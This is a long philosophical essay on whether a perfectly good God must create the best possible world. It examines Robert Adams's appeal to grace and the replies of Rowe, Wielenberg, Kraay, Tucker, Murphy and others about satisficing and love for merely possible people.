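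Adams has a simpler reply, because "merit" can mean two things. Gale takes it to mean moral desert, which people acquire by what they do. Adams's revised definition, which Gale leaves out of the passage he quotes, concerns how valuable someone is compared with others. A creature can be more or less excellent without having done anything to earn it. Later in the 1972 paper, for example, Adams describes dogs as more excellent than goldfish because they are more intelligent and capable of higher satisfactions. God can therefore love a less excellent creature graciously without knowing about any misdeeds.

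The phrase "undeserved personal favor" suggests Gale's reading, but existence is also undeserved in the weaker sense that nobody could have earned it beforehand. Gale considers this sense and grants that one can give a benefit to something neither deserving nor undeserving, even a chair. He rejects it as a reply because he wants a kind of grace that would reconcile God with moral evil, and he thinks only grace towards people who have misused their freedom could do that. Adams's reply to Plato does not require grace of that kind. Adams defined grace as a kind of love in 1972, but in his 1973 comment on Plantinga he used the word more as Gale does, writing of "helps of grace" by which God might lead people to live sinless lives freely.

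Gale also argues, in a note that credits Pruss, that if God can be gracious to deserving people, being gracious to the undeserving has no special value. But Adams never said it did, and his remark about the best possible creatures implies that God can be gracious to anyone.

Gale's criticism does show that it would be unwise to explain moral evil by grace. He mentions another of Turner's suggestions, that we imagine parents who deliberately conceive a child with a defective moral character when they could have had one without it. Few of us would think that loving the child regardless of his character excused them. Middle knowledge may matter even if we accept Adams's revised definition. Vitale concedes that if people have undetermined free will and God has no middle knowledge, God could not have created the world out of a desire to love specific individuals, because he could not have known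 which individuals it would produce.

### Choosing creatures and choosing worlds

Grover thinks that Adams's claims about grace are arguably correct but beside the point. Adams argues that God does not have to choose the best possible creatures, whereas (P) concerns the best possible world. The two may be very different. The eighty best musicians in the world would not make the best orchestra if they all played the violin. Grover thinks that a world with only the best creatures would be drearily uniform, and he sees no reason to suppose that the best world would contain any of them.

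Leibniz, who is probably Adams's main target, did not believe in a best possible creature. He ranked whole worlds by features such as harmony, and thought that the best world was both the simplest and the most varied. He also distinguished God's antecedent will, by which God considers each possible thing by itself and favours its existence in proportion to its goodness, from his consequent will, by which he considers entire worlds and makes the final decision. Grover admits that the antecedent will seems to conflict with grace. But God decides what to create by his consequent will, and in doing so he never selects creatures solely for their own goodness. Grover concludes that Leibniz's account of that decision is as compatible with grace as any other.

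Grover also doubts that Adams's idea extends from creatures to worlds. Grace is a disposition to love persons, and a world is not a person. John's gospel says that God loved the world, but Grover thinks nobody should take this to mean that the world has a soul for God to love.

Adams's paragraph about grace concerns the best creatures and not the best world. But earlier in the paper he treats these separately, saying that the creatures whom God wants to create and love need not be the best possible creatures "or included in the best of all possible worlds". His argument also does not require God to love a world, because in choosing a world God chooses who will live in it. If God wants to create Cy and Di, and they do not exist in the best world, that desire gives God a reason to make some other world.

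It is harder to say whether the God Leibniz describes would be gracious. Suppose he creates Ann because the world with the greatest harmony happens to include her. His comparison of her world with Cy's has settled which of them exists, even though he has not compared the two as individuals. Vitale objects that if creation is an act of love, God should want us for our own sakes, and it should not matter very much whether we are needed for the best world.

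Still, a God who chose Ann's world for its harmony might then love Ann without comparing her with anyone. Similarly, a couple who want a healthy child may wait to conceive until the mother has recovered from an illness, and then love whatever child they have without reservation. Their care beforehand does not make their love any less gracious. Grover is therefore right that belief in grace does not force anyone to give up (P). But to defend (P) against Adams, he would have to show that a perfectly good God must choose a world by its overall excellence, not only that God could do so graciously.

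### Whether grace is a reason to create lesser beings

Adams says that grace is not a preference for imperfection, so it cannot be a reason for preferring lesser creatures. In his 2006 essay, he imagines a nurse who finds much of the meaning of her life in caring for people who are suffering. Given that they are ill or injured, she is rightly glad to nurse them. But he thinks her compassion also seems to be a motive for preferring a world in which nobody needs a nurse. It would be monstrous for her to spread a disease so that she could be compassionate. Similarly, a God who made his creatures worse so that he could love them in spite of their defects would not be acting out of love for them.

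According to Kraay and colleagues, William Rowe argues that God's grace cannot give him a reason to select a world that is less than the best. Adams can agree, because he defines grace as a general disposition, and a gracious God would love Ann and Bo as readily as Cy and Di. Grace alone therefore cannot explain why God would create one pair and not the other. It only removes the objection that nobody with a perfect character would create Cy and Di when he could have created Ann and Bo.

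The positive reason has to come from Cy and Di themselves. God might see what is valuable in them and want to create and love them, as the woman in the earlier example wants her particular dog. If grace is a virtue, he can act on that desire without first making sure nobody else would be better. In Vitale's theodicy, which combines these two ideas, God creates because he desires to love particular persons. Since he is gracious, that desire does not depend on their being more valuable than others he could have created.

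A defender of (P) can reply that God would also see what is valuable in Ann and Bo. If he wants to love both pairs equally and can create only one, it seems reasonable for him to choose Ann and Bo because their world is better. Adams would answer that a good agent need not always prefer the best. That is convincing for a husband who already loves his wife, but he is not choosing between two women who mean the same to him. If God has no special attachment to Cy and Di, it is hard to see what he would lose by choosing the better world, or why he would love Ann and Bo any less for having chosen them partly for that reason. Adams's defence is therefore much stronger if God can want Cy and Di in particular before they exist.

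## The case that a perfect creator must still choose the best

Someone who defends (P) can accept that nobody in an Adams world has a complaint and that grace is a virtue, and still think that a perfect creator would have done better. In the Adams world X, Cy and Di have 70 each and could not have had more. In the best world, Ann and Bo have 100 each, and God could make either world with equal ease. If he makes X, we can apparently imagine another creator, just as powerful and kind to his creatures, who makes the best world instead. Defenders of (P) think that the second creator would be better than the first, and that the first is therefore not God.

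### Leibniz and Kant

Grover quotes a passage from the *Theodicy* in which Leibniz reasons that, just as a lesser evil is a kind of good, a good that blocks a greater one is "a kind of evil". Suppose a town council builds a car park on the only site where it could have built a hospital. The car park is useful, but the residents may reasonably see it as a loss. Only one possible world can be actual, so any world God makes rules out all the others. By Leibniz's reasoning, X is a kind of evil because it rules out the best world, however happy Cy and Di are.

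The car park is a loss to the people who need a hospital, but if Adams is right about merely possible beings, X is no loss to Ann and Bo, who never exist. Leibniz's comparison therefore works only if the absence of a greater good can be bad without being bad for anyone. Many people believe it can. Adams could agree that it is a pity the best world does not exist, as long as he denies that a perfectly good God must always avoid such outcomes.

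Leibniz also held that God is under a "moral necessity" to make the best world. According to Rowe's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that if God chose anything less, it would logically follow that he lacked wisdom, goodness or power. Leibniz added that God would blame himself for the imperfection of a lesser world, and that this self-blame is incompatible with his perfect happiness. But God would be right to blame himself only if making a lesser world were a fault, which is what Leibniz needs to show.

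Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, spells out the reasoning about wisdom and goodness. A God who was satisfied with giving less than he could would seem less than perfectly benevolent. If he was perfectly benevolent, some other failure must explain his choice. Perhaps he did not see that he could do more, or saw it and failed to apply what he knew. Perhaps he did not prefer the better world, or preferred it and chose the other anyway. The list is persuasive because it seems to cover every explanation. Adams's gracious God fits one of the last two descriptions, but Adams denies that either has to be a failure.

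Immanuel Kant argued in his lectures on philosophical theology that if a better world than the one God willed were possible, a better will than God's would be possible too, because "that will is better which chooses what is better". Some being could then have that will and be more perfect than God, which Kant considered absurd.

Kant called his premise indisputable. Grover replies that this is the claim in dispute, and that Leibniz likewise assumed God could not have done better than he did. The premise seems obvious because we think of someone who chooses to help rather than harm, but a shopper who picks the better of two coats does not have a better will than one who picks the other. Kant needs a reason to think that choosing between worlds is like choosing between helping and harming, even when the lesser world harms nobody.

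### Doing no wrong and being unsurpassable

William Rowe (2002) argues in *Can God be Free?* that even if Adams is right that God has no moral duty to create the best world, God may still have to create it because he is perfect. Creating it may be supererogatory, meaning morally good beyond what duty demands.

Suppose your neighbour gives a kidney to a stranger and you do not. You have done nothing wrong, and the stranger has no complaint against you. But your neighbour has done something better, and if the two of you are otherwise alike, she may well be the better person. This matters far more for God than for you, because God is supposed to be the best possible being. Rowe finds it inconceivable that a supremely perfect being would knowingly bring about less good than he could.

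Philip Quinn had reached a similar conclusion in *God, Moral Perfection, and Possible Worlds* (1982). According to Kraay and colleagues, Quinn thought that a God who chose a world as Adams describes would be a good moral agent, but that a better agent would be possible. Quinn held that an omnipotent and superlatively good agent would make actual a world of unsurpassable moral goodness from among those within his power. He did not need to show that making a less than best world is wrong, because an agent can do nothing wrong and still be less good than another could be.

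In *Defending Divine Freedom*, Senor separates blamelessness from goodness by imagining a man called Adolf, whose nature leads him to commit mass murder whenever he has the chance. Senor supposes that we cannot blame Adolf for what he could not help, but Adolf is still not perfectly good. So a perfect being must be more than blameless. The example does not show how much more, though, because Adolf has a terrible character, and nobody thinks that a God who creates less than the best has one.

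Rowe describes Adams as showing that God need not be doing anything morally wrong, but Adams argued about character as well as duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness*, a perfectly good being has the best desires and traits of character, and its actions are unsurpassably excellent. Grace is supposed to be one of those traits. Adams says a perfectly good agent must satisfy the moral ideal, and he could add that no being could be better than one who satisfies it completely. But he argued only that choosing a lesser world need not show a defect in character. Rowe can grant this and still ask whether choosing the best world would have shown a finer character.

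His objection depends on God's duty requiring less than the best God can do. Human duty requires less than the best largely because doing the best requires a sacrifice, as it does for a kidney donor. Kraay reports Chris Tucker's argument that going beyond moral duty necessarily involves a sacrifice, such as suffering or giving up some well-being, and that God cannot make one. Kraay disagrees, because volunteers often go beyond their duty without suffering or losing any well-being.

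If Tucker is right, Rowe cannot say that making the best world would be a good deed beyond God's duty. He would have to say either that it is God's duty, though owed to nobody in particular, or that it is morally no better than making X. In a 2004 book with the same title as his article, Rowe did argue that God may well violate an obligation by choosing less than the best. He cannot make this stronger claim while granting Adams everything about duty.

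### From a better world to a better creator

We can set out the reasoning in steps, using two principles that Kraay states separately:

1. God knowingly makes X when he could have made a better world.
2. If God could have made a better world, then, other things being equal, he could have acted better.
3. If God could have acted better, then, other things being equal, he could have been better.
4. God could not have been better.
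5. So God does not make X.

Leftow points out that we need further premises to get from the value of a world, which is something God produces, to the moral goodness of God himself. Steps 2 and 3 supply those premises.

Adams should deny that step 2 counts against a God who makes X. He might instead deny step 3, because acting better does not always make someone a better person. Two lifeguards may be equally brave although only one has ever had to rescue a swimmer. But the lifeguards differ in their opportunities, whereas God has the same opportunity whichever world he makes and knows exactly what he is choosing. If making the best world would have been the morally better act, and nothing prevented it, we do seem able to learn something about him from his choice of X.

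Keller, in *On Perfect Goodness*, finds a different problem in moving from acts to agents. He argues that a being who freely performs its best possible act deserves more moral credit than one who performs it of necessity. If God's nature makes him choose the best world, a being who chose it freely would have greater moral worth. Keller concludes that the usual idea of God's perfect goodness is incoherent. His argument gives Adams no reason to think that X would be a better choice, but it does suggest that a God who must create the best may be surpassable too. Defenders of (P) can reply that an act deserves full credit when it comes from a good character, even if a being with that character could not have done otherwise.

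Leftow thinks step 4 is also open to question. Nobody in the same world could be morally better than a perfect God, but Leftow suggests that such a God could himself have been better in another possible world. Someone who accepted this would not have to dispute steps 2 and 3. But Adams wants to say that God is perfectly good in the sense believers intend, and many of them would be surprised to hear that God might have been better than he is.

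The words "other things being equal" give Adams two ways to resist step 2. He can say that the greater value of the best world does not by itself make creating it a better act. Or he can accept that it does, other things being equal, but say that God's love for Cy and Di makes other things unequal. The second reply assumes that God can have a special love for people before he creates them.

Adams gave up the most popular way of attacking Rowe when he granted that there is a best world. Rowe combines steps 2 and 3 in one principle: if an omniscient being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. Critics often object that the principle sets an impossible standard if there is always a better world. Senor, following Edward Wierenga, thinks the principle might be very plausible if there is a best world and much less so if there is not.

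van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, makes a similar concession. He sees no reason to believe Rowe's principle if God could always do better. But he suggests a more plausible one: if God can bring about a state of affairs that is as good as any he can bring about, then he cannot do less good than he can. If there is a best world, this principle rules out X.

Van Inwagen's own example shows why such a principle is attractive and where it may go wrong. He imagines a principle for mothers, that a perfect mother never knowingly leaves her children at greater risk than she has to when she could reduce the risk without sacrificing anything. He then imagines the Devil asking a mother called Susan to pick any probability above zero that her son will come to a bad end. Whatever she picks, she could have picked a smaller number, so he thinks her failure to do so does not count against her.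 If the Devil had allowed her to pick zero and she had picked one in ten, we would think much less of her. But that is because her son would bear the risk, whereas nobody is harmed when God makes X instead of the best world.

### Whether more good makes a better act

Leftow gives two cases in which more value does not seem to make an act morally better. In the first, two lifeless worlds differ only by an extra grain of sand on a beach in one of them. He assumes that a grain of sand is good, so that world is very slightly better. But a creator who added the grain would not be more generous, since nobody would receive it. In the second, two painters of equal moral standing each finish a canvas and destroy it before anyone sees it. One painting was more beautiful, but that does not make its painter a better person.

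These cases show that step 2 is not true of every kind of value, but they do not show that it fails for happiness. A defender of (P) could restrict the step to worlds that are better for their inhabitants, or to worlds that are morally better, which is how Quinn ranked worlds.

Leftow replies to the second restriction that one world is often morally better than another because of what creatures freely do in it, and that God could not cause their choices without taking away their responsibility for them. If so, God might do his best and still get a worse world than he hoped for, through what Leftow calls moral luck. This would excuse a God who aimed at the best world and ended up with X, but not Adams's God, who makes X on purpose.

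The restriction to happiness is harder to answer, since Ann and Bo are happier than Cy and Di. But generosity doesn't depend only on how well off the recipients end up. Two couples might each give their child the best life that child could have had, even though one child is somewhat less happy than the other because of a condition without which she would not have existed. Both couples have been equally generous. Likewise, a God who makes X gives Cy and Di as much happiness as they could have had in any possible world.

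Unlike the couples, who did not choose which child to have, God chooses whom to create. A defender of (P) will say that he should have chosen the recipients to whom he could give the most. That may be right, but generosity to Cy and Di cannot be the reason, since they would get nothing. The reason has to be a concern for how much happiness there is, whoever has it. Adams does not think that a perfectly good agent must always act on that concern, though a convinced utilitarian does.

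Leftow sets out another of Rowe's arguments for his principle. The worlds a creator finds acceptable indicate how good he is. If he is willing to make X, another creator could have higher standards, reject X and make something better. Leftow replies that a creator with the best possible standards might still tolerate a lesser world, and that we have no clear reason to prefer Rowe's explanation that the creator's standards could be higher.

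Leftow's reply concerns a creator who has no best world to choose, but Adams can make a similar reply when there is one. A man who will adopt only the cleverest dog in the county is more demanding than a woman who takes in a good-natured stray, but we would not say that he has higher moral standards. So Rowe must show that God's willingness to create Cy and Di would be a lapse in his standards, when it might be part of what makes those standards good.

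### Caring about things in proportion to their value

Wielenberg (2004), in *A morally unsurpassable God must create the best*, argues that appealing to grace cannot defend a God who creates less than the best. On Kraay's account, such a God may well show grace but lacks another virtue, a disposition to pursue intrinsically valuable states of affairs in proportion to their value. A state of affairs is intrinsically valuable if it is good in itself, apart from anything it leads to. Rowe's examples include someone being happy and someone loving another person.

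The virtue is familiar. Suppose a man spends all evening looking for a favourite umbrella when he could have visited a lonely friend in hospital. He had not promised to go, and the friend was not expecting him. We may still feel that he cares too much about the umbrella, or too little about his friend. This is a flaw even if he is neither envious nor cruel.

In the example, the best world has a total value of 200 and X has 140. A God who cared about them in proportion to their value would be drawn more strongly to the best world. He cannot divide his efforts between the two, as a person might divide a day between two good causes. So he would make the best world unless something else moved him to make X. The virtue Wielenberg describes resembles Leibniz's antecedent will, by which God favours things in proportion to their goodness.

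Wielenberg's argument is harder for Adams to answer than Plato's appeal to envy, because it does not require God to have a vice. God also seems able to have both virtues. He could make the best world because he cares about things in proportion to their value, and then love Ann and Bo regardless of whether they deserve it. A God who makes X appears to have one virtue fewer than that God.

Adams might reply that we should not love people in proportion to their value. A good father does not love his gifted daughter more than her ordinary brother. But Wielenberg's virtue concerns the pursuit of valuable states of affairs, and a father can love his children equally while thinking that some states of affairs are better than others. If he could give one of them either a treat worth 140 or a treat worth 200, loving his children equally would give him no reason to choose the one worth 140.

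A better reply starts from Adams's remark that nothing in a gracious God's character would require him to choose creatures for being the best. A disposition that always made God choose the most valuable world might be such a requirement. If grace governs the choice of whom to create, a perfect being may not be able to have both grace and this disposition in the form that Wielenberg's argument needs. We would then have to decide which of the two belongs to the ideal, and counting virtues would not help.

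This reply works only if grace governs God's choice of what to create, and not merely how he loves the people he has already decided to create. Moreover, Adams's remark is about the best creatures, and the best world need not contain them. Neither side can settle the dispute by building its preferred virtue into the definition of perfect goodness, because the other side would have no reason to accept that definition.

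The umbrella case supports Wielenberg because the man had little to weigh against his friend's company. We judge a woman differently if she spends Saturday with an old friend when she could have done more good by volunteering. Her friendship gives her a reason that doesn't depend on the day's total value. Creation would be like her case only if God had a comparable reason to want Cy and Di.

### Murphy on what gives God reasons

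Mark Murphy, in *God's Own Ethics* (2017), rejects a more basic assumption, shared by most people in this debate, that a perfect being would have to promote the good of creatures unless it had some reason not to. In *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, he says that an absolutely perfect being never intends evils, and that it may promote the well-being of creatures but need not. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *God's Own Ethics* gives the example of malaria. On Murphy's view, God is no less perfect for allowing it, even if it serves no greater good.

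The view depends on a distinction between requiring and justifying reasons, which Rutledge and Wessling explain in *God of Holy Love*. It is irrational not to act on a requiring reason unless you have an adequate reason to do something else. A merely justifying reason makes an action rational, but it isn't irrational to decline to act on it. A fire in your kitchen is a requiring reason to leave the house, while a sunny afternoon is only a justifying one.

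Murphy thinks that creatures' well-being gives God justifying reasons to promote it. The fact that something is bad for a human being does not entail that everyone has a reason to prevent it, so any such reason needs an explanation. Murphy argues that the usual explanations depend on facts about human beings and their relations to one another, and that these may not hold between us and a fundamentally different kind of being. If he is right, the happiness of Ann and Bo would justify God in making the best world, and the happiness of Cy and Di would justify him in making X, but he would not have to make either.

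This supports Adams's conclusion about God, but it does not show that (P) is false. (P) concerns a perfectly good moral agent. Murphy denies that a perfect being must have the familiar kind of moral goodness, which involves promoting the welfare of others, so he could accept (P) and say that it does not apply to God. Adams could not easily do the same, because he thought that Jews and Christians could call God perfectly good by their own moral standards, and love is central to those standards.

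Rowe's objection also applies to Murphy's view. The kidney donor had only a justifying reason to give her kidney, yet we admire her for acting on it. So even if nothing requires God to make the best world, a being who made it might be better than one who did not. To answer this, Murphy must also claim that God's perfection does not depend on how much he promotes the good of creatures.

Van Inwagen holds that creatures are good only by sharing in God's own goodness, so that creating them adds good things without adding to the total goodness there is. But then it is unclear whether one possible world could be better than another, since every possible world includes God. Van Inwagen raises this doubt himself and deals with it by comparing creations without counting God. Adams's question assumes that there is a best world, so someone who rejects that comparison is no longer answering it.

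Murphy defended his position again in *God Is Not Best-Acting* (2022), a reply to Richard Swinburne. Swinburne holds that a perfectly good God would always perform the best action if there were one. Murphy thinks Swinburne has not shown that this follows from God's absolute perfection, and that we should not expect anyone to show it. He starts from the idea of an absolutely perfect being and asks what explains the requiring reasons that Swinburne thinks it has. He would be begging the question if he denied that God has such reasons simply because the evils in the world would otherwise count against God's existence. Swinburne and his defenders cannot answer Murphy by repeating that a perfect being would obviously care about everyone's welfare.

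In a 2021 book, Murphy gave God a different kind of requiring reason. As Rutledge and Wessling describe this later view, God's perfection gives him reasons to refrain from various kinds of relationship with limited beings, depending on how limited they are and how intimate the relationship would be. God may still enter such relationships if he has adequate reasons. This view is even further from the idea that he must produce as much creaturely good as possible. But it may not suit Adams either, since a reason for God to keep more distance from more limited creatures is hard to combine with his loving them without worrying about how excellent they are.

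### What each side can take for granted

Critics can't answer Rowe by saying that God is perfect, so making X can't have been a worse act than making the best world. That reply assumes that an unsurpassable being can choose a surpassable world, which is the point Rowe's argument disputes. Kraay makes the same complaint about replies to a related argument, which supposes that there is no best world.

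Rowe has to be equally careful not to assume his conclusion. He says that many people will find his principle plausible, if not self-evident, and supports it by saying that any being who knowingly does less good than it could is not the best possible being. But this is very close to what he set out to prove. It will convince those who already think that, when someone knows what he is doing and nothing stands in his way, we can judge how well he has acted by the value of what he produces.

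Adams's aim is limited, so he is entitled to rely on what Jews and Christians believe about grace, and this gives him some protection. Grover agrees that Leibniz's reasoning is out of place in the Bible, where God finds everything he has made very good, which does not mean the best. But Grover thinks that the idea of a metaphysically perfect God is out of place there too, and that the question whether God must create the best arises only for people who also believe in the unsurpassable God of the philosophers. To satisfy them, Adams would have to show that wanting to create and love Cy and Di could be a good enough reason for such a God to pass over the best world.

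## Whether love can favour people who do not yet exist

Kraay gives the example of a woman who leaves her savings to her children, although the money would have saved many lives if she had given it to a charity that fights malaria. Kraay grants that ordinary morality permits her choice because of her special relationship with her children. Adams seems to need a similar permission for God, who passes over the best world because he wants to create and love Cy and Di. But the woman's children already exist and she has cared for them for years, whereas Cy and Di do not exist when God decides which world to make. Adams himself relied on the difference between actual and merely possible beings when he argued that God cannot wrong the people he never creates. If God cannot wrong Ann and Bo because they do not exist, it is hard to see how he can love Cy and Di before he creates them.

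### What kind of choice Adams defends

Philosophers disagree about whether Adams's God needs a special reason to favour Cy and Di. He would not need one if he were satisficing, which means choosing an option because it is good enough while knowing that a better one is available. According to Kraay, David Lewis was apparently the first to call Adams's God a satisficer explicitly, in 1993, though Michael Slote had linked Adams's argument with satisficing in 1984. Kraay also reads Adams this way, taking him to argue that a man may satisfice by breeding goldfish when he could have bred cats or dogs, and to infer that God may satisfice in choosing which world to create.

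This reading would be a problem for Adams if Kraay is right that nobody has shown divine satisficing to be coherent or proper. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, agrees that satisficing is hard to defend but denies that Adams relies on it. He thinks Adams's God engages in motivated submaximization, which means aiming at the most good but accepting less because of a countervailing reason.

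In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker describes a satisficer, Suzy, and a motivated submaximizer, Mary. Suppose each is selling a house, has offers of £300,000 and £310,000, and takes the lower one. Suzy does so because £300,000 is all she wants, not to save herself trouble or do anyone a favour. Mary would like the extra £10,000, but the other buyer would evict her elderly tenant. Both women know exactly what their options are and how they rank.

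Tucker applies the second idea to families. Suppose one option is best for your family and also leaves everyone else better off than they would have been. Another is good for your family, though not as good, and does the most for everyone else. You might want to do as much good as you can and agree that the second option is better overall, but still choose the first because of your special connection to your family. Tucker suggests that Adams can say the same of God, who aims to make the world as good as possible but has special connections with certain people.

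As evidence, Tucker cites the passage in which Adams says that other considerations might lead a perfectly good agent to limit his kindness to someone. That passage explains why God might give Cy 60 when he could have had 70, but not why God would pass over the best world. Adams's remarks about grace suggest that God may pass it over simply because he wants Cy and Di. A gracious God need not be aiming at the best world, as Mary aims at the best price, or at some lower level of value, as Suzy does.

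Kraay and Tucker disagree partly about what "satisficing" means. Kraay objects that Tucker defines it too narrowly, since none of the accounts Kraay had criticised required the agent to aim only at a limited amount of good. Tucker allows readers to count motivated submaximization as a kind of satisficing if they prefer. But it matters a great deal whether God has a reason to make X other than its being good enough.

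Perhaps he does not need one. In his later paper, Tucker answers the three most prominent objections to satisficing, though he thinks there is still no good positive argument for it. He proposes that once an option is good enough, the fact that another is better justifies choosing that other option but does not require it. If this were true of God's choice, God could make X without any special attachment to Cy and Di. However, Tucker explains what is good enough in terms of the agent's own well-being. It seems reasonable to turn down a little more happiness for yourself when you already have plenty. Adams would have to show that it is equally reasonable for God to turn down a much happier world.

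If God does need a countervailing reason, it must be a very good one because, as Kraay points out, a consideration countervails in the relevant sense only if it justifies choosing the lesser option. So a reason that excuses a human parent may not excuse an unsurpassable God.

### Ties to merely possible people

Kraay objects first that nobody can have an actual relationship with someone who is not actual. He sees no reason why Adams's point about obligations should not hold for other relationships too.

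Tucker had tried to answer this worry with an example. A woman might make financial decisions now that will benefit any children she has later more than the children of strangers. If she may favour her actual children, he asks, why not her possible future ones? Kraay finds this an odd defence of Adams, who denied that we have present obligations to future generations. But he acknowledges a referee's point that the woman's choice might be justified even if it does not rest on a relationship.

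Adams could accept that point and explain the woman's partiality conditionally, as he explained duties to future people: if she has children, they will be hers, and the money will be for them.

Her situation still differs from God's, because her savings do not determine which children she will have. The money will go to Tom if she has Tom and to Tessa if she has Tessa. She favours her own possible children over other people's, but does not favour any of her own over another. God has to choose whether to create Cy and Di or Ann and Bo, and whichever pair he creates will be his own.

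Kraay also suggests that your relationship with your children may be special because you helped to bring them into existence, which you did not do for the strangers your money could have saved. God can't appeal to this, because he would have been just as much the cause of Ann and Bo as of Cy and Di. Kraay is surely right about this, but Adams said that God might want to love Cy and Di, not that God prefers them because he would be their creator.

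### Wanting to love someone

Hasker defended Adams's appeal to grace but doubted that God could create out of love for particular creatures. In a passage from *The Triumph of God over Evil* (2008) that Vitale quotes, Hasker says that before God decides to create, there are no creatures to love, but "only a set of abstract possibilities". Vitale replies that God creates out of a desire to love certain individuals, which is different from already loving them. Adams had similarly written in 1972 of "the desire to create and love" a group of possible creatures.

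The distinction helps because we can want things that do not exist. A couple trying for a baby may want very much to love a child, even though they have no child and may never have one. They do not need a relationship with anybody to have this desire. Likewise, God's desire to love Cy and Di would be a fact about God, and he could have it whether or not they ever existed. This seems a good answer to Kraay's objection about relationships.

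But the couple want a child, not a particular child picked from all those they could have. God could want Cy and Di in particular only if he had middle knowledge or controlled everything that happens. For believers who reject both, Vitale suggests that God might aim at a type of being, as human parents do, and resolve to love whichever individuals of that type come to exist. This would give God a reason to create human beings rather than something more excellent, but no reason to prefer Cy and Di to Ann and Bo if Ann and Bo are also human and differ only in being happier.

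A desire to love someone may also justify less than love does. One doctor might turn down a post where she would save many more lives in order to stay with her husband, who cannot leave their town. Another might turn down the same post because she hopes to meet somebody in the town and fall in love. We can sympathise with both, but the first seems to have the stronger reason. Vitale already loves his wife, so his example of his own marriage is like the first doctor's case, while a God who wants to love Cy and Di is more like the second doctor.

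Vitale could answer that the second doctor does not know whom she will meet, whereas a God with middle knowledge knows what Cy and Di would be like. He also suggests that God's desire to create us may be at least as strong as any human desire to have children. Even if it is, a strong desire is not always a good reason, and we would still need to know why God's desire for Cy and Di entitles him to pass over a better world.

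### Whether perfect love would be equal

Kraay next supposes, for the sake of argument, that God can love merely possible people. Love could then explain God's choice if he loved Cy and Di more than Ann and Bo. But many believers think that a perfect God loves everyone equally. Kraay borrows the philosopher Jeff Jordan's description of such love as wide and flat, meaning that it extends to everybody and is equally intense for each. If God's love for actual people must be like this, Kraay argues, it is hard to see why his love for possible people would be different.

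Jordan rejects the view he describes. Talbott explains in *The Topography of Divine Love*, a reply that shares its main title with Jordan's 2012 article, that Jordan starts from the principle that a property that would be a deficiency in a human being cannot be a perfection in God. Jordan thinks someone who loved every stranger exactly as much as her own children would lack the deep attachments that make our lives rich. He concludes that loving everyone equally is not a divine perfection. He also argues that to love people in the deepest way, God would have to make their interests his own, and that God cannot do this for everybody because people's interests conflict.

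If Jordan is right, Adams can say that God loves some people more than others. But Talbott points out that a life without deep attachments might be deficient even though a life of equal love would not be. We cannot be close to everyone because we have little time and meet few people. God has no such limits, so he could be deeply attached to everyone he creates. Parents often find that they love a second child as much as the first, without loving the first any less. Talbott also objects to calling such love "flat", because the word suggests a thin sort of love, when God might love each of us far more intensely than any parent could.

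Talbott answers the argument about conflicting interests by distinguishing what people want from what is best for them. When his children squabbled in the back of the car, he could settle the dispute in one child's favour without loving that child more. He also argues that people's best interests never conflict in the end, because a harm to someone you love is also a harm to you. This claim is much more controversial, but he does not need it to show that loving people equally is compatible with loving them deeply.

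Ross Parker also replied to Jordan in *Deep and Wide* (2013), and Kraay agrees with these critics that Jordan's argument fails. Jordan has not given up his view. Parker's *Review of Love, Divine and Human* describes a later exchange with Talbott in which Jordan argues against an "Equality" model of divine love and for a "Variability" model.

Even if Talbott wins this argument, Kraay gets only part of what he needs from it. Talbott bases his case for equal love on the duty of parents to love all the children they choose to bring into the world. God freely creates everybody, so God must love all created people equally. A God who makes X and loves Cy and Di equally meets this requirement and, if Adams is right about merely possible beings, has not been unfair to Ann and Bo.

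Kraay's main concern, though, is what justifies God in choosing the lesser world, not whether the choice is fair to Ann and Bo. Suppose God's love for possible people is a kind of goodwill, so that he wants each of them to flourish if they exist. He could have this goodwill equally towards all four, so it would give him no reason to create either pair rather than the other, and the best world would still be better. Adams therefore needs God to want Cy and Di in a way that he does not want Ann and Bo.

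### Preferring some people for no further reason

One of Kraay's referees suggested that God might love all possible people equally and still prefer to create some of them, because people are not fungible. Parents would not accept a different child in exchange for their own, as they would accept one ten-pound note for another. Kraay replies that God's preference must either have a ground or have none. He has already rejected causality and love as grounds, so he considers a brute preference, which has no reason behind it.

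Kraay accepts that people can rationally act on brute preferences. He might read a trashy novel instead of Flaubert simply because he feels like it, but nobody thinks he is an unsurpassable chooser of novels. He doubts that a perfectly rational God would have any brute preferences. Even if God did, Kraay can't see how they could outweigh the reasons a perfectly good being already has to choose the best.

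Adams could say that God's preference has grounds of a kind that Kraay leaves out. A scholar who has spent her life on Welsh poetry can talk for hours about what makes it beautiful. She may be unable to say why she did not study Persian poetry, and may even admit that it is richer. She has plenty of grounds for loving Welsh poetry, although she has none for preferring it to Persian. Similarly, God might see a great deal to love in Cy and Di without thinking that there is more to love in them than in Ann and Bo.

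This makes God's choice look less like a whim, but the difficulty remains. The scholar has only one life, and perhaps she took up Welsh poetry because her grandmother recited it to her. God has no such history with Cy and Di, and he would see what is lovable in Ann and Bo too, so the greater value of Ann and Bo's world would still seem to decide the choice. Adams has to maintain that a perfect being who wants Cy and Di may decline to compare the two worlds.

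### A reason that adds nothing to the world's value

Kraay's last objection is that a bond between God and his favoured creatures would have to be special enough to justify an unsurpassable being in choosing a lesser world, but not so valuable that it makes that world the best one. Suppose that God's bond with Cy and Di adds 70 to the value of X. X is then worth 210, more than the 200 of the world with Ann and Bo, so God has not chosen less than the best. Kraay does not see how anyone could solve this problem.

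The second half of the objection assumes that God's bond can justify more only by adding more value to the world, which we need not accept. In Tucker's family example, suppose that the first option gives your family 30 and everyone else 50, while the second gives your family 20 and everyone else 100. The second is better, by 120 to 80. If your love for your family made the first option better overall, an outsider choosing between them would have reason to pick it too. But she has no such reason and should presumably pick the second, so your love gives you a reason that it does not give her.

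Philosophers call a reason of this sort agent-relative, because it is a reason for a particular person and not for everybody. Tucker says in a footnote that we should not assume that whatever affects the quality of a choice also affects the quality of the options. He recognises that some philosophers would include the family tie in the value of the outcome, but says that people can think such ties matter without doing so.

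If God's reason for wanting Cy and Di is agent-relative, it can be as strong as you like while X stays at 140, so it cannot be too strong in the way that Kraay fears. God's love for his creatures is presumably good in itself, and a possible world includes everything, so we should count that love when we rank the worlds. But if he makes the best world he will love Ann and Bo, and that love counts too. The rest of his reason for choosing Cy and Di need not be counted in the ranking.

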